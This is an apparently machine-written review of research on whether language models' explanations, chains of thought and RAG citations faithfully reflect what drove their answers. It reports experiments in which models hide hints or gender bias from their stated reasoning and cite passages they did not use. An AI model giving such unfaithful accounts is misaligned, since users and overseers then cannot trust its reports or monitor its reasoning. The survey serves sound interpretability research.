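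The weak point in all these systems is the translation, because the checker has no access to the original sentence. If a model translated the friction fact as "every force raises the temperature of every object", Isabelle could prove that magnetism warms the sticks. Quan and colleagues test for contradictions among the translated facts by using Isabelle to try to prove a falsehood, which succeeds only if the facts contradict each other. This test does not catch a wrong "every" or "some". When they removed the step in which a language model reviews such words, the number of explanations that passed barely changed, but people found more errors in the translations. *FormalScience* (2026) describes the same danger in physics, where formal code can compile even when its meaning has changed from the source.

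In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas statutes, rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. A model that makes the same mistake in both directions could still pass. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) concludes that no single check is enough and combines a language model's review with numerical tests and a test for vacuously true statements.

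Even a perfect translator could not fully formalise some texts. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) points out that the strong guarantees hold when a task is fully formalisable, but policies and legal texts state only parts of their logic. It proposes formalising those parts and leaving the rest in ordinary language, so a language model must again judge part of the argument.

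## Are explanations written beside an answer faithful?

Most current language models write their own explanations, in the same fluent prose as their answers, without using a store of facts or a proof checker. This takes much less work than building a WorldTree or an entailment tree, and it can be done for any question. How much such an explanation can show about the model depends partly on whether the model produces it before or after the answer.

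If a system answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. It may still be accurate, because the model that writes it may have access to whatever led to the answer, but the design does not ensure this. At most, the design ensures that the explanation supports the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

If a system writes its explanation first, the explanation can influence the answer. A designer can ensure that it does by giving a second model only the explanation, much as FRESH gives its second model only an extract. Even then, the first model may compute an answer beforehand and encode it in its choice of words, as Yu and colleagues' selector did.

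Today's chatbots usually produce the answer and the explanation in a single pass of one model, in either order. Both then come from the same weights and the same question, so they may have a common cause. But training can also teach a model to answer correctly and to explain convincingly as two separate skills. Even when the explanation comes first, the model has the question in its input and can answer from it without using the explanation.

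### Learning to explain from people

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. One pair, labeled "contradiction", is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The workers already knew the label when they wrote each explanation.

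Camburu and colleagues then trained networks to give both labels and explanations. A network that chose the label first labelled 84.0% of the test pairs correctly, the same as a network that gave no explanations. But when they read its output for 100 pairs, they found that only 35% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct. In another design, one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64%.

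Explaining before answering probably accounts for only part of the difference. The network that reached 64% used attention, which let it refer back to individual words as it wrote, while a version without attention reached 50%. The researchers had also selected the answer-first network for accurate labels, not good explanations.

They took the result as a reason to be more confident that the network reached correct labels for the right reasons. Label leakage weakens that argument, because a network can predict the label from the human explanation alone about 97% of the time. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, list set phrases that made this easy. Workers often wrote "X implies Y" when the first sentence supported the second, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" when the two conflicted.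 A network trained on such explanations can produce the phrase that matches whichever label it predicts, and the second network can infer the label from that phrase.

The 2019 paper also shows that the explanations can contradict each other. Given a picture caption about a man snowboarding in midair, the explain-first network labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" true, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. It labelled "The guy is outside" false, with the explanation that snowboarding is *not* done outside. Camburu and colleagues found no such contradictions when they searched by hand, but they did find them by training another network to work backwards from a contradictory explanation to a sentence that might produce it. Starting from 9,824 test pairs, they estimated that they had found 443 distinct contradictions with realistic sentences, a success rate of 4.5%.

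They point out that contradictory explanations can still be faithful, since a model might detect a dog in an image when asked one question and miss it when asked another. In the snowboarding case, the label came from the explanation alone, so the absurd sentence did lead to the wrong answer and was faithful even though it was false.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA in a dataset called CoS-E. The correct answer appears in 58% of these explanations. They fine-tuned GPT, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write similar explanations without being given the right answer. BERT then received the question, GPT's explanation and a candidate answer. Its accuracy on development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. But on a harder version of CommonsenseQA, with five options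 instead of three, the same method scored 55.7% on the test questions, a point below BERT without explanations.

BERT's answers depended on the explanations to some extent. When Rajani and colleagues made 50 explanations misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But BERT did not always follow the explanation. GPT once wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, which supported the right answer, but BERT picked a different option, so a user would have seen an explanation that didn't support the answer beside it.

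Rajani and colleagues also tried the opposite order, giving GPT an answer to explain. The explanations from the two orders were often identical or nearly so. For a question about where a hiker put his food, GPT wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" before the answer and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" after it. The wording doesn't show which explanation might have influenced the answer.

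### Do the answer and the explanation share a cause?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found that the design with the strongest guarantee of faithfulness is poorly suited to commonsense questions. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A second model that receives only this explanation and the answer options has to infer the question. Even with human explanations, withholding the question lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 68.6% on the five-option version of CommonsenseQA.

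Machine-written explanations did worse. Using T5's explanations, the second model chose the correct answer 45.5% of the time when T5 wrote only an explanation, and 53.2% of the time when T5 produced an answer and an explanation in one pass.

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore turned to the one-pass model and tested whether its answers and explanations were connected. They added random noise to the vectors of the input words. Both outputs withstood mild noise and broke down at about the same noise level. If only one had broken down, the two could hardly have had much in common.

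They also identified the input words that mattered most for T5's answer, hid them throughout the data and retrained the model. This damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also damaged the answers more than hiding random words did.

T5 passed both tests on all three datasets, but the tests are fairly easy to pass. Enough noise makes the question unreadable, which would ruin both the answer and the explanation even if they were unrelated. Any sensible explanation will also depend on many of the same words as the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

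### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains. Because the chain comes before the answer, a tester can alter it and see whether the answer changes.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the written reasoning of a chat model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question gives the share of an imaginary population that owns a television and the share of those owners who have at least four, then asks what share of the whole population has at least four. The model correctly multiplied 30% by 24% and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue, it arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and chose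 4.67%, so the written calculation had clearly influenced the answer.

They also cut chains off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The table gives their scores for both tests. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
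|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain mattered least for school science, the subject of WorldTree. Without a chain, the model gave the same answer to more than 90% of ARC questions, so a chain about friction and rubbing would probably have explained an answer the model was going to give anyway. Such a chain could still describe the model's internal process correctly. Lanham and colleagues had no independent knowledge of that process, so their tests can't show whether it does.

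On the algebra questions, the chain changed more than 60% of the answers. This is good evidence for the main defence of written reasoning, that a model may need it for hard problems. Replacing the chain with an equally long row of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not help. Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, so the phrasing probably did not encode hidden information. The best explanation, at least for this model, is that the content of the steps helped.

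Even if the model needs the chain of reasoning to reach its answer, the chain may be incomplete. The model may use every written step and also be influenced by something it doesn't write down.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written explanations are faithful in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples that were biased towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that accuracy could drop significantly and that the models frequently wrote justifications for the wrong answers.

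In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example that needs no biased prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

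They turned this comparison into a general measure. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. For a question x and a concept C, the measure compares two quantities:

effect(C) = average over changes to C of KL(answers after the change, answers to x)

mention(C) = average share of explanations that cite C as a reason

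faithfulness(x) = correlation between effect and mention, over all concepts in x

KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities move. In the nursing example, averaged over the two versions, the explanations cited gender 0% of the time, age 67% and skills or character 84%. If gender had an effect of 0.5 and the other two had effects of 0.1 each (invented numbers), the correlation between effects and citation rates would be −0.98, close to the least faithful score possible, −1.

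With this method, Matton and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures on answers to questions about social bias. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Naming the concept is more useful than giving a score alone, since an employer who knows that a model's explanations hide gender bias can stop using the model to compare men with women. However, because the score is a correlation, explanations that cite every influence in the right proportion, but only rarely, would get a perfect score.

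*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) applies a similar idea to e-SNLI by inserting single words. Adding "exultantly" to one pair changed a model's prediction from neutral to contradiction, and the new explanation mentioned the word. Adding "grayish" to another pair also had a large effect, but the explanation did not mention the word. People would not expect "grayish" to matter much, so its effect could only be found by experiment.

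The usual test for reasoning models is to plant a hint that favours one option, then count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in cases where it changed the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

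Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final text. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains, compared with 28.6% of the final texts. A keyword count is crude, because a chain can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. But the gap is large, and many users read only the final text.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

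Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue from evidence of this kind that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A transformer performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any readable account must omit most of them. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The models also mentioned the hint much more often when given larger computing budgets.

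Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, but some omissions matter more than others. An applicant rejected because of gender has little use for an explanation that leaves this out, even if it is accurate about everything else. The support from other measures is also weaker than it looks, because Zaman and Srivastava found in earlier experiments that several such measures did no better than chance at picking out the faithful explanation.

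The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint often biases the reasoning as the model writes it, so the chain is not just justifying a fixed answer. The steps would then lead to the answer, even though the model might have written different steps without the hint. If this is right, deleting a step could change the answer, suggesting that the chain is faithful, while a hint test would judge the same chain unfaithful.

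### Explanations that make predictions

A tester can check some explanations against the model's behaviour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe a model that rejects an applicant for a senior programming job. In a new session, the tester asks it to change a few words of the résumé so that it would recommend the applicant. The explanation passes if the model recommends the applicant when it judges the edited résumé in another new session. They also had models list or black out the words that mattered most. With those words hidden, the model should no longer be able to give an answer.

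The results varied with the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model wrote edits to film reviews that reliably reversed its classification of them, but it was poor at listing the words the classification depended on. On simple reading puzzles, it was good at listing the words its answer depended on, but its edits did not reliably change the answer. Rewording the requests made little difference. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people cannot generally trust these explanations, and have even less reason to trust free-form ones, which cannot be checked this way.

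A pass is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone can reverse a model's verdict on a film review by changing "excellent" to "terrible", without knowing anything about the model. The test is therefore informative mainly when the model relies on something a person would not expect.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, and uses other models as the observers. The explanations of every model tested raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. Chains of thought gave the same overall result as explanations written for users.

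This is strong evidence that written explanations are more than decoration, but two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong even with the best explanations. An explanation can also help with prediction on most questions while hiding a bias on the few where the bias decides the answer.

### Are newer models more faithful?

The answer depends on what researchers measure. Larger models do better on some tests and worse on others:

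| What the test measures | Effect of greater model size |
|---|---|
| How often the chain changes the answer (Lanham and colleagues) | Lower at 175 billion weights than at 13 billion on seven of eight tasks |
| Whether explanations mention influential words (*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*) | Higher |
| Whether cited concepts match influential ones (Matton and colleagues) | Lower |
| Whether explanations help to predict behaviour (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) | Higher up to a modest level of ability, then no clear trend |
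| How often chains acknowledge hints (Young) | Matters less than training method and model family |

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a model could edit a text to change its own prediction, as in the résumé example. Success rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size, one of the clearest improvements found.

The decline that Lanham and colleagues found doesn't contradict this. Their test scores a model as more faithful when its answer depends more on its chain of thought, and a more capable model needs the chain less. They confirmed this with addition problems, where chains mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. A large model might therefore write an accurate account of a sum it could have done without one. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) also points out that the original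 trend came from a single family of models.

Training for reasoning seems to have improved faithfulness on hint tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. But these tests may be less informative for newer models. Anthropic reported this problem with its existing tests of Claude Opus 4, which used planted clues much less often than earlier models did. Ignoring hints is an improvement, but a model that does so could still omit other influences from its chains of thought.

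According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI test in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. The published figures therefore do not settle whether the newest models' explanations are faithful, or support a general claim that faithfulness has risen or fallen from one generation of models to the next.

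Researchers are also trying to train models to give faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with one-word explanations and found that the improvement carried over to other styles, though its tests of longer explanations were limited. *Position* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its behaviour on altered questions matches the reasons it gave. It is hard to know whether a better score means a more faithful model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even tests with a known right answer depend on particular tasks and ways of building them, so a model could learn to pass them without becoming more faithful elsewhere.

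### Retrieved facts and generated reasons

A retriever only selects from WorldTree facts that people wrote before BERT received the question, so it cannot alter a fact to fit an answer. A user can check those facts against a textbook.

The retrieved facts do not depend on BERT, so they do not show how BERT used them. An explanation written by the model can at least contain information about the model, but the model can also produce new reasons to support whatever answer it gives. One of Hase and colleagues' systems was designed to write a supporting explanation for every candidate answer before choosing among them.

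GPT-3.5 did something similar in the nursing example without being designed to. When the woman was the younger applicant, one of its explanations cited her problem-solving skills. When she was the older applicant, another cited the life and work experience that a 54-year-old was likely to have. An employer who checked these reasons against the two descriptions would have found nothing wrong with either reason.

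## Do citations show which passages a model used?

Many current chatbots cite sources for their answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a retriever finds passages related to the question, a program numbers them and adds them to the prompt, and the language model marks each sentence of its answer with a passage number. These passages play the same role as WorldTree's facts did for BERT, but BERT's users saw the facts the retriever ranked highest, while a RAG model chooses which passage to cite. That choice might reveal something about how the model reached its answer.

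Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the passage influenced the sentence. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and one retrieved passage names Berlin. The model can take the answer from that passage and cite it. It can also produce "Berlin" from knowledge stored in its parameters and then cite the passage because it agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The user sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

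A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants support for a statement. Whether the model used the cited passage matters more when the sources disagree or change. A model that starts from a remembered answer may cite the one passage that agrees with it and ignore three that do not. If the publisher later corrects the cited passage, the model may keep giving the old answer.

Some systems write the whole answer first and look for sources in a separate step, so their citations can be faithful only by accident. In the experiments below, the passages are in the prompt from the start, and the model writes the citations along with the answer.

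### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding words from the model's answer to an unrelated passage. They used Command R+, Cohere's model with 104 billion weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), states the test's assumption that the model is post-rationalizing if it cites a document that just happens to contain the words "Emperor penguin". By this standard, up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful.

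Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model:

1. Give the model a question and five passages, and have it end every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. From one of its sentences, copy the four consecutive words with the most letters to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. Run the model again with the same prompt apart from those four words.
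4. Find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one, and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

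They also tested three search agents, which are models trained to run their own searches before answering. Their developers trained all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn a higher reward. The reward came mainly from giving the right final answer. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
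|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For the original model, about one in seven citations moved on NQ and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. These three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its low rate.

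The search agents did no better than the model they came from. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a seven-point change but could easily have missed a two-point change. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searching so that every model received the same passages, and the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves. Still, the result is to be expected, since the rewards don't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage.

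### An inflated measure

A citation might move for reasons other than the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | words not planted)

In the main test, the second term is zero because the prompt without the four words is identical to the original prompt. The model therefore repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

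Subtracting the citation rate without the planted words matters a great deal in another version of the test, in which Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Because they had selected passages that the answer cited, the original model cited the passage 100% of the time without the planted words. After the planting, it cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time if any citation of the passage counts, which would suggest widespread post-rationalization without the subtraction. The attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 points. When they counted only citations on the matching sentence, the rate was between 11% and 20%.

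According to Khan and Bhuyan, Wallat and colleagues reported rates without such a control and counted only answers that repeated the planted words. Even with nothing planted, answers contained those words in 60% to 74% of cases. The 57% figure may still be right, but it comes from a different model and a different way of counting, so the gap between 57% and 14% can't be read as a difference between the two models.

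### What a moved citation means

Four words at the end of a plot summary were enough to move the citation there from an article that answers the question. This is good evidence that the model's citations depend partly on matching words.

This result is weaker evidence that the citation was unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages could cite it to follow that instruction. The four planted words may also have influenced the second answer, which begins with them. If so, the new citation would be faithful in a narrow sense. The first citation could have been faithful too, since the article about Ledger may well have contributed to the first answer.

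A citation that does not move shows even less about which passages the model used. The model might remember that Ledger played the Joker and cite the article because it matches the answer better than an altered plot summary does. The test measures how easily matching words lead the model to cite a passage, so the 86% of NQ citations that did not move cannot be counted as faithful, and the 14% that did move is not an estimate of the share that are unfaithful.

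### Changing the fact instead

A tester can check whether an answer comes from the passages by changing the relevant fact in them and asking again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six open models in *Cited but Unused*, mostly by altering dates. For example, if the passages date *The Dark Knight* to 2008, the tester changes every 2008 in them to 1979 and asks for the year again. An answer of 1979 must come from the passages, while an answer of 2008 comes from the model's parametric knowledge.

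The share of answers from parametric knowledge ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as to the others. No passage in the altered material contained the dates these answers gave, so the citations were wrong.

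These percentages depend on how far the date is moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% when it moved by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. The model seems to rely less on a passage when its date is implausible, which is often sensible. The experiment shows which source the model uses when the passage and its memory conflict. The two usually agree, and an answer of 2008 could then come from either or both.

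In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave both the altered date and the date it had learned in training, and included a warning that the source seemed wrong. A user learns more from such an answer than from a citation because the answer shows both sources and the conflict between them.

Most automatic citation checks use another model to judge whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Abbas and colleagues found that a standard check could not tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They had replaced the remembered date in every passage, and the check seems to have failed to detect the change. Three other checking models did no better. Abbas and colleagues argue that support is uninformative because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary text, where such a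 passage usually exists, but it doesn't explain their result, since none of their passages contained the remembered date.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of citations inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document stating that Kampala is the capital and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied individual internal vectors from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect:

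score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers starting a citation to ending the sentence. A score of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the behaviour of the run with the relevant document, and 0 means it had no effect.

An early layer modifies the vector for "Uganda" where the name appears in the document. Later processing passes a signal to "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet copying that word's vector was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that the model cites a document largely because it names the same thing as the question. Many components in the middle layers also contribute. Corrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but none could restore most of it alone.

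The researchers expected the vector for the answer, "Kampala", to be decisive if the citation depended on how the model had reached the answer, but it was not among the strongest influences. They could also control citations almost independently of answers. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening the components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

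This is the best available explanation of why planted words can attract a citation, but it is not conclusive. The planting test used a different model. In the examples van Dort and Heuss describe, the relevant document names Uganda and gives its capital, while the irrelevant one does neither. A test with a document about Uganda's lakes would show more directly whether the name alone is enough. They also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how much citing and answering overlap. The same adjustment raised the share of HotpotQA answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the mechanism they found covers little of what a model needs for questions that require several sources.

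### Measuring each passage's influence

Developers can also ignore the model's citations and measure each passage's influence directly. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which applies the comprehensiveness measure to one passage at a time. Like other deletion tests, it can miss evidence that appears in two passages.

ContextCite repeatedly removes random groups of passages or sentences and fits a simple formula to the results, which gives each passage or sentence a weight. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports ContextCite's main finding, that removing high-weight text lowers the answer's probability more than removing low-weight text. The random removals sometimes take out both copies of repeated evidence, but the formula still assumes that separate contributions can be added together.

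Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, compares the passages a model cites with the passages that influence its output. It removes each of ten passages in turn and measures how much the answer's wording and the list of citations change. On the HotpotQA question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two passages that annotators had marked. But ProvenAI rated one of the cited passages as low in influence and seven uncited passages as influential.

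The cited paragraph in this example counted as weak only in comparison with the other passages, because ProvenAI sets its threshold for each question at or above the median influence score. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the ten passages averaged 0.97, so even the lowest was at least 0.7. Removing almost any passage changed most of the wording, which counts as influence even when the answer is still yes. Faizan and Alharthi turned the removal test off for their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about eleven times as many model runs, so they give no figure for how common such mismatches are.

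Abbas and colleagues had the labels needed to test leave-one-out more thoroughly. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, leave-one-out scores distinguished them only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages worked better, at about 79%. But even this comparison mainly detects whether the model already had the fact in its weights, and a model that has the fact can still take it from the passage.

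Leave-one-out is also slow. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, replace it with a prediction. Their method is for language models that developers have turned into classifiers, which choose among given options without writing any text, much as BERT does. It has three steps:

1. For about 45,000 training questions, remove each sentence of the document in turn and record the change in the probability of the model's choice.
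2. Add up the attention that the model's final tokens give to each sentence, separately for each part of the network that computes attention.
3. Train a weighted sum of these attention values to predict the changes from step 1.

After this training, Jevidence ranks the sentences during the same run that produces the answer, adding only 2% to 7% to the time. In tests on models based on Google's Gemma, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and a version of ContextCite with 128 extra runs took 68 to 88 times as long. On 20 of 24 models, people had also marked Jevidence's top-ranked sentence as evidence more often than leave-one-out's.

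Jevidence beats leave-one-out, the method it was trained to imitate, because the comparison measures how well each finds good evidence for the right answer. Cheng and colleagues clearly distinguish this from finding what influenced the model. Some of the advantage comes from a flaw in leave-one-out, which can miss evidence that a document states twice because removing one copy leaves the other. But Jevidence also tends to find the right evidence when the model chooses the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues count this as robustness, and it is useful to someone who wants to correct the answer. It is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model went wrong, because good evidence for the right answer is unlikely to have caused the wrong one.

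### Pages that a model finds but doesn't use

A search can return the right evidence without affecting the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

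With its own search tool, Luna answered in 53.6% of cases from the snippets on the results page, without opening any page. Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations the same fixed search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. The cited page contradicted the answer 6.4% of the time in the first case and 2.3% in the second. Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but in Wallat and colleagues' terms they are incorrect, and a reader can catch them by opening the page.

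Models may skip pages more often on certain kinds of question, so this comparison does not prove that skipping causes the errors. A smaller experiment on 50 claims about sport gives better evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant Wikipedia page among the search results, it accepted an outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening a page. It never accepted one when the relevant page was already in the prompt. For Qwen3 8B, having the page in the prompt only halved the errors, from 16 of 49 to 8.

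Walters and colleagues examined the remaining errors by estimating how highly each possible answer ranked at each layer. In one test, the prompt stated that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle and included his current Wikipedia page, which gives Barcelona. When Qwen3 8B failed on such questions, the new club typically ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but below it in the last few. The page had influenced the model's processing without changing its answer, which a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model "used" the page would hide. However, the prompt also named the old club, so the page conflicted with other text as well as with the model's memory.

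### Rewarding faithful use of evidence

If rewarding correct answers does not improve citations, developers can reward the use of evidence as well. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this with VERITAS, a training method for search agents. A judge model checks whether the reasoning after each search draws on what the search returned, and a simpler test checks whether the answer appears in the reasoning. In the version that uses both, the reward is:

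R = correct answer + 0.05 · reasoning uses evidence + 0.02 · answer follows from reasoning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models that receive a fixed set of passages. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning and an answer. CRAFT rewards the model for the right format, the right answer and a list that matches the passages annotators marked. A judge model adds a reward when the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed passages, agrees with them and leads to the answer.

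The models in the table have 7 billion weights. The VERITAS row gives averages over seven question sets for the version without the last term in the formula. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct one exactly, and faithfulness is the share of outputs that pass the judge's check.

| Method and questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Faithfulness before (%) | Faithfulness after (%) |
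|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, seven sets | 43.1 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 69.7 |
| CRAFT, MuSiQue | 35.8 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 83.9 |
| CRAFT, HotpotQA | 56.5 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| CRAFT, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 96.8 |

Accuracy and faithfulness both rose in every row. CRAFT's gains look much larger partly because it started from a model with no training for the task, while VERITAS started from the design of Search-R1, which already rewarded correct answers.

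The judge's reward contributed little to CRAFT's gains. Without it, accuracy on MuSiQue still reached 51.5% and faithfulness 82.0%. Some of the rise in faithfulness also came from practice with a demanding format. Before training, the model passed the judge's check on MuSiQue 76.5% of the time when it wrote only reasoning and an answer, but only 58.5% when it also had to write a plan and a list of passages. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, could not handle the full format and answered almost nothing correctly after training.

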